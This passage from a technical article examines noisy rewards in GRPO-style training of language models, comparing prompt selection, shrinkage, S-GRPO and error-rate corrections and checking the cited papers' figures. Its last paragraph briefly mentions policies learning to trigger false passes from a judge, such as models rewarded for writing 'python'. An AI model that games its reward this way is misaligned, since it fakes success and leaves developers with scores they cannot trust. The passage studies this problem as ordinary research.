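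DECOMPR did best on both measures, but it changes much more than the SNR. It checks some facts with tools and some constraints with programs, assesses travellers one at a time, and gives more weight to those who are hard to please. Favouring those travellers changes the standard and could improve fairness even if the judge made no errors. Shifting weights explained at most about 7% of the variance in Gemini's scores, so holding them constant would raise an SNR of 1 only to about 1.08 and the average sign accuracy from 75.0% to 75.6%. That seems too little to explain DECOMPR's gain.

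The other rows also suggest that noise was not the deciding factor. Scoring fixed dimensions was about half as noisy as giving an overall score for eight travellers, but it led to lower group utility. DECOMPR's lead over the overall score in fairness grew from 2.7% on easy tasks to 11.2% on hard ones, while its lead in utility shrank from 11.2% to 5.8%. This only partly supports Zheng and colleagues' claim that DECOMPR's advantage grows with difficulty, as their theory predicts.

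### Choosing prompts with more signal

The SNR also rises if the responses differ more in quality. Without changing the judge, a developer can do this by training on prompts where the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a method called Pilot-Commit to do this in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*. For pass-or-fail scores, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of responses that pass, so it is highest when half of them pass. They argue that GRPO's updates are also largest at that pass rate. In a group of eight responses, the positive advantages add up to 4 when four pass but only 2.6 when one does.

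Pilot-Commit first generates a few responses to each of three times as many prompts as it needs. It keeps the prompts whose pass rate is between 12.5% and 75%, and generates the rest of the responses only for those. The range leans towards hard prompts because prompts tend to get easier as the policy improves, so a prompt that the policy rarely solves may soon become informative, while one that it nearly always solves is unlikely to become informative again. If every pilot response passes, the method drops the prompt permanently. In a separate check with ordinary GRPO, 81.2% of the prompts that the policy fully solved in one pass through the data were still fully solved in the next.

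Kim and colleagues tested Pilot-Commit on mathematics problems with four models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. With 64 or 128 responses per prompt, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many responses as Pilot-Commit to reach the same accuracy. For two of the four models, that accuracy was Pilot-Commit's own best, not GRPO's. With 16 responses per prompt, the pilot stage used half of them, and GRPO needed only 1.0 to 1.4 times as many. Each training step also took longer with Pilot-Commit, at 299 seconds instead of 248 for the largest model.

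These experiments used automatic checks of mathematical answers, which make relatively few errors, so most of the variance in the scores was signal. With a noisy judge, the same rule could pick the wrong prompts. Suppose the responses to one prompt have a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.5, and the responses to another have a signal variance of 0.25 and a noise variance of 2. The scores vary more on the second prompt (2.25 against 1.5), so a rule based on score variance would select it. But the judge gets 80% of the signs right on the first prompt and only 61% on the second.

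False passes can cause the same problem. If the policy never solves a prompt but the judge randomly passes 30% of wrong responses, the pass rate looks ideal. A pilot of 16 responses would keep this prompt 97% of the time, and all of the variance in its scores would be noise. Kim and colleagues name noisy rewards as the most immediate open problem for their method.

One remedy is to score each pilot response twice and select prompts by the covariance between the two scores. Independent transient errors add nothing to this covariance on average, so it estimates the variance of the stable part of the scores. Scoring twice doubles the number of judge calls in the pilot stage, and the covariance still includes persistent error along with the signal.

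### Shrinking scores towards the group mean

A developer who can't make the scores more accurate can still change how much the policy learns from them. Under the normal model, the best estimate of a response's true gap is ρ times its observed gap, so a natural correction is to move every score towards the group mean:

estimate = group mean + ρ × (score − group mean)

In the first grading of the blue-sky explanations, the scores were 8, 6, 7 and 5. Shrinking them toward their mean of 6.5 with a reliability of 0.5 gives 7.25, 6.25, 6.75 and 5.75. Response B is still below the mean and behind C, although its true quality is above both. Shrinking all the scores in a group by the same factor doesn't change their order or which ones are above the mean. It therefore can't improve the choice of the best response, but it does make that response's score a more realistic estimate of its quality.

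Shrinkage can improve training when reliability differs between prompts, because it changes each group's weight. In the previous section's example, half the prompts had an SNR of 1, and the responses to each of the others were all equally good. Multiplying each group's advantages by its reliability removes the prompts with equally good responses from the update. Training then takes half as many responses to reach a given precision as it does with GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. The multiplication has to come after that division, which would otherwise cancel it.

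The reliability for each prompt is hard to estimate. Scoring four responses twice gave a 95% interval for the SNR of 0 to 54, so a developer would have to pool similar prompts and assume that they have the same reliability.

Shrinkage can change ranks when responses in the same group have different reliabilities. Suppose the policy's average is known to be 7, and the signal variance and the noise variance of a single score are both 1. One response scores 9 in a single call, and another averages 8.5 over four calls. Their reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, so the estimates shrink to 8.0 and 8.2, and the second response moves ahead.

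### Giving lopsided groups less weight

Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, apply a form of shrinkage to pass-or-fail scores. Their concern is that a policy can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, or reason well and still give a wrong answer. Their method, S-GRPO, assumes that each score is the reverse of the true one with the same probability p, independently of the others. If a share r of the group passes, the estimated share that is truly correct is

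t = (r − p) / (1 − 2p)

S-GRPO then multiplies all the advantages in the group by

w = (1 − 2p) × √(t(1 − t)) / √(r(1 − r))

This is the estimated correlation between observed and true scores, the counterpart of √ρ in the normal model. Shen and colleagues derive it as the factor that brings the noisy advantages closest to the true ones in average squared distance. For groups of eight, it gives these weights:

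| Responses that pass | Weight if p = 0.10 | Weight if p = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.42 | 0 |

At an error rate of p = 0.15, the method ignores a single pass among eight responses, because random errors would produce 1.2 passes on average even if every response were wrong. This avoids rewarding the policy for wrong responses that pass by mistake, but it also discards the first correct responses to hard prompts.

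A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 56.0% on four mathematics tests when trained with S-GRPO, 51.5% with GRPO, and 53.5% with Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The Dr. GRPO figure comes from an earlier paper. Shen and colleagues averaged the three best checkpoints of each of their own runs, which tends to inflate the score of a method whose results fluctuate. When they randomly reversed 20% of the rewards, GRPO made no meaningful progress in 100 steps, while S-GRPO kept learning.

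Shen and colleagues set p in S-GRPO by hand rather than estimating it from the data. The best value was 0.10 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.15 for a smaller one. Finding the best value for a model may take several training runs.

### Correcting for known error rates

If false passes and false fails have different rates, and the developer knows both, a simple formula makes the scores right on average:

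corrected score = (score − false-pass rate) / J

where J is Youden's index, 1 minus the two error rates. With 10% false passes and 20% false fails, J is 0.7, so a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14. A correct response passes 80% of the time and averages exactly 1, and a wrong one averages exactly 0.

But the formula subtracts one constant from every score and divides by another. GRPO then subtracts the group mean, which cancels the subtraction, and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the division. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, point out that the correction therefore has no effect on ordinary GRPO. They replace GRPO's divisor with an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free scores would have.

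In a large group, the noise-corrected GRPO of El Mansouri and colleagues multiplies GRPO's usual advantages by the inverse of S-GRPO's weight. Suppose the judge fails 10% of correct responses and passes 10% of incorrect ones. When half the responses pass, S-GRPO multiplies the advantages by 0.80 and noise-corrected GRPO multiplies them by 1.25. When one in eight passes, the factors are 0.42 and 2.4. The methods differ because El Mansouri and colleagues want the average update to match what an error-free judge would produce, even if individual updates become noisier, while Shen and colleagues accept a smaller average update in exchange for less noise. Neither method changes the SNR within a group.

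Most of El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments use Dr. GRPO, with one pair of error rates for all prompts. In that setting, the correction only divides every advantage by J. This is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1/J and the weight of any KL penalty by J. A developer could try both adjustments without knowing the error rates.

The error rates of real reward models were estimated by setting aside 20% of the training problems and altering half of the correct answers to make them wrong. Correcting for these rates raised a small Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K from 52.5% to 59.2%. The other gains with real reward models were between 0.1 and 4.5 points. The altered answers may not resemble the mistakes a policy makes, so the estimated false-pass rate could be inaccurate.

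One comparison also suggests that many of these gains could be due to chance. El Mansouri and colleagues applied the formula to ordinary GRPO without changing the divisor, which by their own argument should have no effect. Accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. If the 3.7-point drop came from variation between training runs, most of the reported gains are no larger than that variation.

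Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call the same formula the backward correction. They also propose a forward correction that needs only the false-fail rate, f. It multiplies the gradient of each passing response by f and of each failing response by f − 1. On average, correct responses then get a weight of 0 and wrong ones −J, so the expected update points in the same direction as with an error-free judge.

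The uncorrected scores already have this property, because correct responses score higher than wrong ones by J on average. The forward weights are the original scores minus the constant 1 − f. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected update, and subtracting the group mean afterwards would remove the constant. If the training code uses the weights in place of group-relative advantages, as the published algorithm does, the policy learns mainly from failures when f is small. This substitution could affect the results whether or not the judge makes errors.

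The forward correction improved accuracy in practice. Cai and colleagues used a rule-based checker and estimated its false-fail rate by having a small language model recheck rejected answers. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 31.6% | 39.7% | 41.1% |
| Small language model | 27.0% | 32.1% | 29.6% |
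| Checker, with the language model able to overturn rejections | 30.1% | 40.1% | 39.3% |
| Checker with forward correction | 33.7% | 42.5% | 43.1% |

Letting the language model overturn individual rejections helped in only one of three cases, perhaps because it also accepted wrong answers. Cai and colleagues still describe the benefit as reliable.

When Cai and colleagues overestimated the error rates, which makes the divisor J too small, the backward correction got worse. The forward correction hardly changed, as one would expect if the false-fail rate only shifts a constant.

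The MATH-500 error rates that Gupta and Joshi cite appear to come from Cai and colleagues, who calculated them as percentages of all 500 items, not separately for correct and wrong responses. The rates therefore can't be used directly to calculate J. Cai and colleagues also list all 52 of the rule-based checker's errors as false passes, although they say elsewhere that such a checker should make no false passes.

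Even accurate rates become outdated if the policy learns to trigger false passes, as the models rewarded for writing "python" did. A developer therefore has to keep checking new responses against a trusted standard, an expense the automatic judge was supposed to avoid.
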